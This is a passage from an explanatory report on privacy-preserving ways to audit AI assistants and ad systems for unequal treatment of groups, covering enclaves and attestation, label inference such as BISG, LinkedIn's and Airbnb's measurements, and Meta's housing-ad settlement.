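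Cryptography can also protect data during calculations more complex than addition. In *PrivFair*, Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues (2022) split a company's model and an investigator's test data among servers, which ran the model on the data without revealing either to any server. The investigator got only the results, such as how often the model gave a favourable prediction to men and to women. But these were small models that classified images or rows of a table. The same method would probably be far too slow for a language model with billions of parameters processing long conversations, so sealed hardware is the more practical choice.

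### What sealed hardware can prove

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a processor that encrypts its memory and blocks access even from the machine's operating system. The operator can start a program in it and supply data, but isn't supposed to be able to look inside or change what the program does. Intel, AMD and Arm have versions, and Nvidia offers one for its AI chips.

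People who send data to an enclave need evidence that it is running the right program. The processor provides this through remote attestation, in which it signs a report that includes a hash of the program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes three checks on the report. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the fingerprint must match a program that the recipient trusts, and the report must contain a random number that the recipient has just sent, which rules out a copy of an old report.

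The report establishes which program is running. Somebody still has to read the code to find out whether the program does what it should.

### How Google analyses private recordings

Google has used enclaves to analyse text from Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that records and transcribes speech. The developers wanted to know whether people were recording meetings, reminders or notes to themselves, without reading the transcripts. The system, which Google calls provably private insights, works as follows:

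1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it and settings such as epsilon.
2. A key service, which itself runs in an enclave, controls the decryption keys. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the service's code and the access policy both appear in a public log that is hard to tamper with.
3. The key service gives the key only to programs that run in an enclave and match the policy.
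4. One of these programs runs Gemma 3, a small Google language model that anyone can download. Gemma assigns the transcript to a category, and the program then clears the model's working state before the next upload.
5. The system counts the categories, adds noise and releases a histogram. Nothing else leaves the enclave in readable form.

The key service also keeps track of which uploads Google has already used. Without that record, Google could repeat the analysis many times and average away the noise.

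Anyone can compile the published code and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the log. Because phones accept only policies in the log, Google can't secretly give some users a weaker policy than others.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) reports that the system runs on a subset of transcripts from people who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Google had already used the same approach, without a language model, to find new words for its Gboard keyboard. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the keyboard's older method added noise on each phone, at an epsilon of 10 per device per day. The enclave reduced epsilon to about 1.1 per device per week, and the new method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Noisy counting in enclaves therefore works at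 scale and gives much better results than noise on the device.

Cheu and colleagues define the protected unit as a single upload, although Lagzdin and Ramage describe the histogram as having a "user-level" epsilon of 1. The two are equivalent only if each phone uploads once, so the privacy guarantee is weaker for users whose phones upload more than once. Google plans to let the system group uploads by user.

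The language model is also small. In a later talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon says that Google still runs the system entirely on ordinary processors, with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and batches of up to about 100,000 inputs. Running models above 20 billion parameters remains difficult, and support for AI chips is future work.

### An audit built from these parts

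No provider appears to have used an enclave to audit its assistant for differential treatment. The design below combines parts that exist separately.

In an audit, the enclave would keep conversations from the auditor and stop the provider from changing the calculation. This differs from its use in Recorder, where it keeps transcripts from Google, because an assistant's provider usually has the conversations already.

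1. The auditor and the provider settle the code, the model judge and its instructions, the audience cues and epsilon, and publish a fingerprint of each.
2. The provider loads the assistant into the enclave, along with either a fixed set of questions or a random sample of real messages, one per user.
3. The assistant answers each message under two different cues, such as two names.
4. The judge compares the answers without knowing which cue produced which.
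5. The program adds up the scores for each group and task, adds noise, and releases the totals with an attestation report.

Fingerprinting the judge and its instructions would be a change from Google's system. Google's access policy fixes epsilon and the counting program but not what Gemma does before the counting, so Google can supply a new model or prompt at any time. This is safe for privacy because the noise protects people whatever Gemma is asked. In an audit, however, it would let a provider tell the judge to count every evasive answer as helpful, and the attestation report would still be valid.

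The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the fixed-question version. It ties the published score to fingerprints of the model, the audit code and the questions. The auditor never sees the model and keeps the questions secret from the provider, which makes it harder to train the model for the test.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, at 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second and $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An unsealed AI chip produced 202 tokens per second, at $0.12 per 100,000. At those rates, an audit that replays 100,000 messages under two names, with 500 tokens per answer, would take about 21 months and cost $5,800 on one prototype machine, compared with six days and $120 on the unsealed chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect sealed AI chips to reduce the cost to about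 five times that of ordinary ones. The compressed model also answered 51.4% of knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version, so the results of auditing a compressed model may not apply to the one people use.

Larger models can already run on sealed AI chips. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a demonstration with a 32-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H100, using synthetic conversations. A judge of that size should therefore be feasible. Running the assistant itself is harder, because a provider's best model may need many chips, and a faithful replay also requires the assistant's memory, search and filters.

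An audit could use less computing by skipping the replay and only counting refusals by topic and group, as in the earlier design for noisy counts. Only the judge would then have to run in the enclave, but the audit would measure only gaps between groups.

| Part of the audit | Furthest it has got |
|---|---|
| Adding up numbers from many devices with Prio | In real use |
| Small model sorts private text, enclave releases noisy counts | In real use, in Recorder |
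| Model judge compares answers to real messages | Used by OpenAI in 2024, without an enclave |
| Fixed questions with an attested score | Research prototype |
| 32-billion-parameter model on a sealed AI chip | Demonstration with synthetic data |
| Judge grades an AI product's output in an enclave | Suggested by Google for Recorder's summaries |
| Replay of real messages in an enclave | No known example |

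### Can the operator break in?

TEE.fail, an attack that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed in 2025, defeats the newest enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard. This takes about three minutes and requires control of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). SecurityWeek reports that the attack can extract the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, a provider could run any program on an unsealed machine and produce a valid report for the agreed program. It could then read the auditor's secret questions and invent the results.

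Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from the threats they say enclaves can withstand. That exclusion is much less acceptable in an audit, where the organisation under examination may control physical access to the servers, than for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider it broadly trusts.

Some attacks don't need physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to forge attestation reports for the first generation of AMD's current enclave technology. An observer may also learn something without breaking in, for example from the length of an encrypted upload. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), which proposes enclaves for audits of private material, warns that the time a model takes to generate each token can reveal what it is processing.

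The simplest precaution is to put the machines in a data centre that the provider doesn't control. The auditor could also repeat the audit on chips from different makers. Schnabl and colleagues note that the result is then trustworthy if at least one of the chips is secure, but the data leaks if even one is broken. Repeating the audit therefore makes sense for invented questions, which contain no private information, but is riskier for real conversations.

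The chip maker must also be independent of the provider. Cheu and colleagues state this as an assumption of Google's system, which has run on AMD processors. If Google moved the work to its own AI chips, one of the options Tandon lists, users would have to trust Google as both chip maker and provider.

### Who chooses the questions?

The developer of the Recorder app decides what to ask. In an audit, a provider that chose the questions could avoid any likely to embarrass it, and one that only saw them early could train its model to do well on them. The auditor could instead fix the questions in advance, publishing only a cryptographic hash of them before the audit and the full text afterwards, so that anyone could check that the questions hadn't changed.

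Instructions for reading real conversations should be public from the start, because an auditor could misuse them. Adding noise to the results protects individuals but not groups, so an unrestricted auditor could still measure what share of a religious minority's conversations mention debt. A regulator could approve a list of permitted questions, such as whether the assistant refused, that neither the auditor nor the company could change alone.

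### A judge that nobody can check

Attestation can't reveal the earlier problem of a judge that misses more refusals in Indian English than in American English. If the assistant refuses 2% of requests in both, but the judge recognises 90% of the American refusals and only 60% of the Indian ones, the audit would report refusal rates of 1.8% and 1.2%, and the attestation report would still be valid.

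Researchers would ordinarily find the mistake by reading some of the conversations, but the enclave is designed to prevent that. They can test the judge beforehand on public chats and on conversations donated by volunteers, though people may write differently in private. The auditor could also run two judges from different developers in the enclave and release a noisy count of how often they disagree about each group. Frequent disagreement about Indian English would be a warning that at least one judge may be misreading it, while agreement would be weaker evidence that both are accurate, because they might miss the same polite refusals.

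### Conversations that never arrive

Attestation covers what happens to data inside the enclave, but a provider can still choose what to put in. Suppose the assistant refuses 4% of one group's requests and 2% of another's. The provider could double the number of conversations from the first group by adding invented ones with no refusals, which would lower that group's rate to 2%. Google's system doesn't prevent fake uploads either. The noise it adds protects a real person even if an operator surrounds their upload with fakes, but it can't make the totals accurate.

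Receipts would make it harder for a provider to leave conversations out of an audit. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, users can already receive a signed record that links the model, their prompt and the answer. A provider could publish a fingerprint of each day's records before it knew which ones the audit would sample. The enclave would accept only records that matched, and volunteers would check that their own were included. If the provider had dropped 5% of conversations at random, 100 volunteers who each checked one conversation would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing. They would probably find nothing if the provider had dropped only conversations from a country where none of them lived. Receipts also can't show whether the other users are real.

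Some conversations are missing for legitimate reasons. Recorder's histogram leaves out everyone who didn't turn on "Improve for everyone", just as OpenAI's 2024 replay left out chats the company had no permission to analyse.

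## Comparing groups when nobody's group is recorded

A provider can publish refusal rates by group only if somebody knows which group each user belongs to. Usually nobody does, because people sign up for an assistant without stating their race, religion or politics. In some industries, the law forbids companies to ask. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that US credit card companies have to show that they don't discriminate by race, but aren't allowed to ask applicants their race.

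Collecting the information creates a new danger, especially for the people the audit is meant to protect. Staff could reuse a table of users' races for other purposes, including discrimination, and a thief could publish it.

### Where labels can come from

Users can state their own group, but few do. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have answered its voluntary survey, and they are not typical. In one analysis of the survey, 34.6% of White respondents held senior jobs, while LinkedIn's estimate for its White US members overall is 23.3%. LinkedIn tried to correct for this kind of self-selection statistically and got the direction of the bias right, but could not calibrate its size.

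Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the probability of each race or ethnicity from a person's surname and place of residence, using US census tables:

probability of group, given surname and place ∝ share of people with the surname who are in the group × share of the group who live in the place

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the fraction of that group living in the neighbourhood gives a ratio of 0.5 × 3 to 0.5 × 1, or 3 to 1, so a resident with that surname has a 75% probability of being Black.

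BISG assumes that surname and place are unrelated within a group, which is false if, for example, Asian Americans named Kim tend to live in Koreatown. It has few categories and appears to work less well for young people. The Census Bureau publishes figures only for surnames that occur at least 100 times, so for anyone with a rarer name the estimate depends on place alone. Even so, BISG is the standard method in the US. Meta uses it to check its adverts. The US consumer finance regulator used it in a case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019).

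Names are a weaker guide to race without a location. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) had a language model list 1,000 typical Asian surnames. Only 17% of Florida voters with a surname on the list were Asian, partly because the list included Lee, and most Floridians with that surname are White or Black.

An assistant's provider could also infer traits from conversations. LinkedIn considered a similar method, based on the affiliations that members express, but rejected it because it did not want to assign anyone a race and because an affiliation is not a reliable sign of a person's background. A model may also guess gender from a conversation's topic, as Llama did in Zaman and Garimella's test. Since the topic also affects how often an assistant refuses, people with wrong labels would differ from the rest in how often they are refused, which is the outcome the auditor wants to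 measure.

### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose an assistant refuses 5% of requests from group A and 3% from group B, a gap of 2 points. Of the people labelled A, 80% truly belong to A. Of those labelled B, 10% truly belong to A. If the errors have nothing to do with treatment, the auditor will measure

Labelled A: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 3% = 4.6%

Labelled B: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 3% = 3.2%

The measured gap is 1.4 points, which is the true gap of 2 points multiplied by 0.8 − 0.1. An auditor who knows how accurate the labels are can divide by 0.7 to recover the true gap, but needs about twice as many people to detect the smaller measured gap.

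This correction fails when the errors are related to treatment. The table below shows four ways 78 refusals could be distributed among 2,000 people, half of them labelled A and half labelled B. The labels are equally accurate in every column, and the true refusal rates are always 5% and 3%.

| Refusals among | Unrelated errors | Gap enlarged | Gap hidden | Gap reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of A labelled A | 40 | 44 | 33 | 24 |
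| 100 members of A labelled B | 5 | 1 | 12 | 21 |
| 200 members of B labelled A | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 900 members of B labelled B | 27 | 21 | 27 | 27 |
| True gap | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Measured gap | 1.4 points | 3.4 points | 0 | −1.8 points |

Labels based on surnames could enlarge the measured gap if the assistant reacts to the surname itself, because it then refuses members of B who have A's surnames about as often as it refuses members of A. The labels could hide or reverse the gap if A is a religious minority and its members labelled B are converts who kept their old surnames. Converts may ask more questions about religion, which the assistant may often refuse to answer.

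Chen and colleagues give an extreme example of how guessed labels can enlarge a gap. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70% of people belong to the advantaged group, and nobody in a poor one, where 30% do. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the other. An auditor who gives everyone the label of their neighbourhood's majority will measure 100% and 0%. The researchers then tested labels based on location with about 17 million real mortgage applications for which the applicants' race was on record. The labels exaggerated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. The exaggeration grew when the researchers used a stricter rule and labelled only people whose probability of belonging to a group was above 90%. This rule excluded 63% of the sample.

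The usual alternative is to keep the probabilities and use them as weights. A person who is 75% likely to be Black counts as 0.75 of a person in the average for Black users, and the remaining 0.25 goes to other groups. Weighting gives better population totals but tends to understate gaps. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, tested it on North Carolina voters, whose race is on file. The true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the weighted estimate was 24.1. The estimate was too low because Black and White voters with the same surname and address area still tend to choose different parties, and weighting doesn't account for that difference.

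If 80% of people with one surname are Black and 10% of people with another are, dividing the difference in outcomes between the two surnames by 0.7 gives the gap between the races. McCartan and colleagues propose a method called BIRDiE that in effect does this for thousands of surnames at once. Its estimate of the North Carolina gap was 48.5 points. The method assumes that surnames make no difference to outcomes among people of the same race in the same place.

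Without some such assumption, the data usually can't settle the question. The table's first column shows 46 refusals among people labelled A and 32 among people labelled B. All 78 could have gone to true members of A, or none of them, so the true gap could be anything from −7.1 to 8.7 points. Kallus and colleagues prove that this problem is general and recommend publishing the whole range of possible gaps. For an outcome as rare as a refusal, that range will often be too wide to be useful. An auditor might do better to ask a sample of users to state their group, making sure that the sample includes enough people whose requests the assistant refused, and then check whether the labels are as accurate for them as for other users.

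### LinkedIn's encrypted measurements

LinkedIn uses BISG to test its ranking systems without storing anyone's estimated race. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, which lets members opt out. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) covers the version now in use.

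Two teams inside the company take part. The responsible AI team prepares each member's probabilities for six racial and ethnic groups, and the product team holds the results of the system under test, such as how good each member's recommendations were. A test has four steps:

1. The responsible AI team applies randomised response to the survey answers, which changes about 5% of them (ε = 4.5), and combines them with BISG estimates. It also lowers any probability above 82.5% by a random amount, so that survey answers don't stand out as certainties.
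2. The teams match their records using encrypted member numbers, then delete those numbers.
3. The responsible AI team calculates each group's average from the product team's encrypted results.
4. The product team decrypts only the averages.

The matching relies on commutative encryption, which gives the same result whichever of two keys is applied first. A toy version raises the member number to a secret power, the key, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose the member number is 5 and the teams' keys are 3 and 7. The responsible AI team turns 5 into 10 (the remainder of 5³), and the product team turns 10 into 14 (the remainder of 10⁷). If the product team goes first, 5 becomes 17 and then 14. Each team encrypts both lists, so the same member has the same code in each, and neither team has to show the other its member numbers. The product team also shuffles the responsible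 AI team's rows before returning them, so that their order reveals nothing.

The averages rely on additive homomorphic encryption, which allows someone without the key to add encrypted numbers together and multiply them by ordinary ones. Suppose two members have results of 0.6 and 0.9, and their probabilities of being Hispanic are 0.8 and 0.1. The responsible AI team can see the probabilities but not the results. It computes, in encrypted form,

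Weighted results: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.57

Total weight: 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9

It multiplies both by a secret random number, say 7, and sends the results to the product team, which decrypts them to get 3.99 and 6.3. Dividing 3.99 by 6.3 gives the average for Hispanic members, 0.63. The 7 cancels out in the division, and it prevents the product team from learning the two totals. To get margins of error, the teams repeat the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

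Osoba and colleagues report results for two systems, one of which ranks members. For that system, they looked for neighbouring pairs in which the lower-ranked member turned out to be more relevant, and tested whether this depended on the members' group. They compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, taken together, with everyone else, because six separate groups would have left too few pairs of each kind. In the top six ranks, they found no significant evidence that the system placed either group too high or too low.

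The test of the other system, which recommends items to members, found no significant differences in recommendation quality among the six groups. However, every group scored below 80% of the average for the full test data. The most likely reason is that the test left out members outside the US and members in certain states with their own privacy laws, so the members it covered were not representative.

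These results are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they may appear. LinkedIn uses the weighting that more than halved the gap in North Carolina, and Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that members with uncertain estimates pull measured gaps toward zero. LinkedIn also counts a difference as significant only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, which for two equally precise averages requires a difference about 40% larger than an ordinary test would at the same confidence level. The intervals leave out any error in BISG, which LinkedIn has not adjusted to its own members.

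Testing and debugging a calculation split between two teams was harder than building the encryption, and took at least ten times as much effort as for a comparable program run by one team. The system adds no noise to the final averages, so LinkedIn depends on internal rules to prevent differencing attacks. Each test needs approval and a minimum number of records, and teams may not repeat a test with only a few entries changed. The design protects members from misuse of the data by either team, but both teams work for LinkedIn, so outsiders still have to trust the published results.

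### Perceived race at Airbnb

Airbnb made nearly the opposite choices in Project Lighthouse, which measures whether hosts accept guests of different races equally often. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how an outside partner records a guest's perceived race from their photo and first name. The project uses perceived race because hosts who discriminate are reacting to the race they think a guest is, so a Black guest whom they take for White is unlikely to be discriminated against.

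Before the partner's labels come back, Airbnb groups the booking records so that several guests share each combination of acceptances and rejections. It then alters some labels so that every such set of guests includes more than one perceived race. Encryption prevents Airbnb from linking the labels back to named guests. In simulations, this protection raised the smallest change that Airbnb could detect by up to 20%. Unlike differential privacy, it doesn't limit what somebody could infer with high probability, because Airbnb aimed only to prevent anyone from knowing a guest's label for certain. Using an outside partner does mean that Airbnb's own staff don't have to produce the labels.

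### What carries over to assistants

LinkedIn's matching and averaging would work for any score, including whether an assistant refused a request. The group labels are harder to transfer, because a LinkedIn profile normally has a real surname and a location, while an account with an assistant may have only a nickname and an approximate location from the IP address. Many users also live in countries that have no tables of surnames by race, or no agreed list of groups. Osoba and colleagues note that the relevant categories in the EU include religion, migration status and Roma descent, and vary between countries. EU law also restricts the processing of such data.

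Chasalow and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their method replaces the surname tables with lists of typical names written by a language model, and estimates how informative the lists are from where the names occur. They tested it on 3.7 million Lebanese voters, whose religious sect is on record. When they estimated the share of young adults in each sect by district, the typical error was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 using location alone, though Roman Catholics were still hard to tell from other Christians with similar names. The method also required the mix of sects in each town, which they took from the same voter file because Lebanon's last census was in 1932. A provider would need another source for those figures, as well as its users' surnames and towns.

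### When the cue matters more than the group

An audit for differential treatment doesn't need any of these labels. An assistant has no direct access to a user's race and responds instead to a name, a dialect or a remark in an old chat. What matters is how the model interprets these cues, just as at Airbnb it is how the host perceives the guest. A White user named Garcia therefore gets whatever treatment the assistant gives to people named Garcia, and correctly labelling that user as White would make the effect of the name harder to detect. In a replay, the auditor chooses the name and so knows the cue without error.

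An audit of who gets worse service should measure users' true group. A replay that changed only names would have missed Rufus's trouble with questions that leave out verbs, even though speakers of some dialects probably got more wrong answers because of it.

An auditor who needs the true group also has to consider which cues the assistant can see, because the accuracy of the statistical methods depends on them. McCartan and colleagues show that weighting is accurate if the probabilities account for everything that shaped the assistant's answer. BISG could meet that condition for a program that sees only a surname and a postcode, but it almost certainly can't for an assistant that reads the whole conversation and years of memories. BIRDiE doesn't need that information, but it fails if the assistant reacts to surnames.

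Replaying conversations with different surnames can partly test whether the surname itself affects the assistant's answers. If the answers change, the provider has found differential treatment and should not rely on BIRDiE. If they don't, BIRDiE becomes a more reasonable way to estimate the group gap. Surnames could still be related to refusals in other ways, for example if people from different countries share a racial category but ask about different things.

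## Lessons from audits of advertising

Online advertising appears to be the only field in which outside audits have been followed by court-supervised measurement of differences between groups. From January 2023, Meta had to keep the audiences of most US housing adverts close to a benchmark for sex and estimated race. An outside firm checked the figures every four months. Meta estimated race with BISG and added noise to protect users' privacy, so the case also tested, on a large scale, methods that an audit of assistants might use.

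### Separating the platform from the advertiser

An advert can reach mostly men because the advertiser targeted men, because other advertisers bid more to reach women, or because the platform's software predicted that men would click. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the software can skew an advert's audience even when the advertiser's targeting is neutral. Outsiders needed several experiments to establish this.

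In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 personal names on two websites that carried Google's adverts. Many searches brought up adverts for public records, some of which implied that the person had been arrested. On the site with more adverts, names given mainly to Black babies were 25% more likely to bring up the arrest version. That version appeared whether or not the company selling the records had an arrest on file, so real criminal records could not explain the difference. But Sweeney could not tell whether the company had chosen the wording for each name or Google had learned which version people clicked on. She also varied the person searched for, not the person searching, so the study provides little evidence about how Google treats different viewers.

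In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) used software to start 1,000 fresh browsers, randomly set half to "male" and half to "female" on Google's settings page, and send them all to the same job websites. Google then showed adverts for a coaching service that promised jobs paying over $200,000 to the male group 1,852 times and to the female group 318 times. Random assignment ruled out differences in browsing history, and a permutation test ruled out chance. However, the researchers couldn't see whether the coaching service had asked Google to target men.

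Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) removed that uncertainty in *Discrimination through Optimization* by buying Facebook adverts themselves. The adverts had the same budget and target audience but different content, a design known as paired adverts. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, those for supermarket cashiers one that was 85% female, and those for taxi jobs one that was 75% Black. Targeting could not explain these differences, because it was identical for all the adverts. The researchers also made some images almost transparent, so that software could read them but people couldn't. Delivery was still skewed, which suggests that Facebook's software was responding to the images themselves rather than to viewers' reactions.

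Facebook could have argued that its ads for lumber work reached more men because more men are qualified for it. To test for a gender skew that qualifications could not explain, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, compared ads for pairs of jobs that require the same qualifications but employ different shares of women, such as delivering for Domino's and for Instacart. They found such a skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn.

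### What Meta agreed to measure

These experiments helped make the case for changing how platforms deliver adverts, but the legal action began before Ali's team published its results, when the US housing department filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018. The Justice Department took the matter to court under the Fair Housing Act with its *Complaint* (2022), and the two sides settled at once. According to ProPublica, this was the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under that law.

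Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. For a company of Meta's size, the required measurement was a much greater burden than the penalty. An earlier settlement had restricted how housing advertisers could target people, but Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could still affect which groups saw an advert.

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) compares a housing advert's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the members of that group who were shown the housing advert.

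Each eligible user counts in proportion to the number of adverts they saw in those 30 days. If 100 eligible men saw 40 adverts each and 100 eligible women saw 60 each, the benchmark is 40% men and 60% women. This reflects how many chances Meta had to show each group the advert, so a group that uses Facebook less gets a lower target.

Meta then calculates what the settlement calls variance, which is different from variance in statistics:

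variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible impressions − share of this advert's impressions|

An impression is one display of an advert. Suppose the benchmark is 50% men and 50% women, and 40% of an advert's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences from the benchmark, ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so Meta would have to move 10% of the impressions from women to men to match the benchmark. Halving the sum avoids counting each moved impression twice. For race, the sum covers four groups: African American, Hispanic, White and everyone else.

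The targets apply to coverage, the share of housing adverts whose variance stays within 5% or 10%. For example, race variance had to be at most 10% for 81% of adverts with more than 1,000 impressions.

To meet these targets, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which intervenes in the auction that decides who sees an advert. In each auction, the advert with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts + quality score

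An advert with a bid of 5 and a quality score of 0.1 has a value of 5 × 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.3 for a user with a 4% chance of clicking. For a user with a 2% chance, its value is 0.2, and it may lose to another advert. If the software estimates lower chances for women than for men, the advert will reach fewer women even though the advertiser bid the same for everyone. The system can double the bid for the second user, which raises the value to 0.3.

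It measures the audience repeatedly during a campaign and raises or lowers bids accordingly. The part that adjusts bids works from a numerical summary of the user and the latest noisy measurement of the audience, and doesn't receive any individual's race or sex.

### What the reviewer checked

Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. The settlement required the reviewer to have expertise in algorithmic fairness and excluded anyone who had worked for either side on the matter. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), dated 30 October, covers housing adverts from May to August of that year.

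| Variance | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Even with perfectly neutral delivery, an advert with 300 impressions would exceed the 5% limit for sex about 7% of the time, so some misses are expected in small campaigns. Chance explains much less in campaigns with over 1,000 impressions, where 11% of adverts exceeded that limit.

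Guidehouse's own coverage figures matched Meta's to one decimal place. This is weak evidence, because Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse learned more from tests in which Meta processed artificial users and adverts. It created these because it had no individual records from the period.

Meta ran the same artificial data 30 times with fresh noise. For one advert, the measured race variance ranged from 3.12% to 14.07%, so it could pass the stricter limit or fail both depending only on the noise. Across all adverts with at least 300 impressions, the noise largely averaged out, with coverage at the 5% limit of 54.1% with noise and 53.5% without. Such noisy figures can therefore support a judgement about thousands of adverts, but not about an individual one.

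Meta also raises any negative count to zero. This introduces a bias, as it does with small groups' refusal counts. It can reduce the variance of adverts with few impressions and so make coverage look better. Guidehouse accepted the practice because an advert can't have a negative number of impressions.

The sampling standard is also too loose. Guidehouse accepts a sample of 385 users for estimating the eligible audience because that gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points, but an error that size in the benchmark is as large as the stricter variance limit. Meta normally samples 6,000 users and expects at least 4,500, which gives a margin of about 1.5 points. Only about 0.5% of adverts had a sample of 385 or fewer on any day, so the fault is mostly in the standard and not in the results.

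To label a user's race, Meta requires a BISG probability of at least 50%. When Guidehouse raised the threshold to 60% in the artificial data, coverage for adverts with at least 300 impressions rose by 1.9 points at the 10% limit and fell by 1.9 points at the 5% limit. A little of this change may be because Guidehouse's version left out noise. Meta had beaten its 10% target for race by 3.7 points, so the choice of threshold, which few people would notice, could account for about half the margin.

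Guidehouse dealt well with missing data. In 1.67% of adverts, the number of impressions counted by sex differed from the number counted by race by more than 20%, for example because Meta couldn't determine where some users lived. Guidehouse counted all these adverts as failures. This lowered race coverage at the 10% limit from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

None of this tests whether BISG identifies people's race correctly, because Guidehouse compared Meta's labels with labels it produced using the same method. Labeling errors unrelated to who sees an advert would make the measured variance too small, as they did with the refusal gap earlier.

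### Testing the system with bought adverts

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help by running 36 pairs of identical adverts, with the system on for only one advert in each pair. Leaving a housing advert undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised other things, including golf, a hair product and university courses, and declared one copy of each advert as housing to switch the system on. Each advert ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

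Meta reports an advert's audience by sex, age and region, but not by race. Researchers built audiences from North Carolina's voter register, which records race, and took only Black voters from some regions and only White voters from the others. They could then use Meta's regional breakdown to count the impressions that went to each race. An auditor can use this method without inferring race from surnames and addresses (BISG) and without learning who any viewer was.

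Imana and colleagues found that race variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system. With the system, it was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. Sex variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

The benchmark is the weakest part of this result. Outsiders can't see how many adverts eligible users saw, so the researchers used the average audience of the adverts that ran with the system as the benchmark. Those adverts tend to be close to their own average, which makes the system look better. But a separate check supports the estimate. The average audience was 42% Black and 58% White, and results from Meta's tool for matching uploaded lists to accounts implied 43% and 57%.

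Alongside the improvement, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people for the same budget when the system was on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. For the hair product, both groups compared saw less of the advert in four of six pairs. This is called levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. The two copies ran on separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have differed between them, but each experiment used three random audiences to reduce that risk.

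The settlement measures each group's share of impressions and sets no minimum for the number of people reached, so an advert can comply even if it reaches far fewer people in one group than in another. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance from a 50/50 benchmark.

Coverage also gives every advert equal weight, whatever its size. The researchers showed why this matters using about 33,000 political adverts that had received 1.3 billion impressions. If Meta left the largest 19% of these adverts out of the system, it could still reach 81% coverage, but the system would miss 79% of impressions. The researchers have no evidence that Meta does this. A reviewer could check by comparing the sizes of the adverts that pass and fail.

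Higher costs can be avoided. Imana and colleagues also split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. This generally reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person, than one campaign using Meta's system. Housing advertisers can't target people by race or sex, so Meta would have to split the budget for them.

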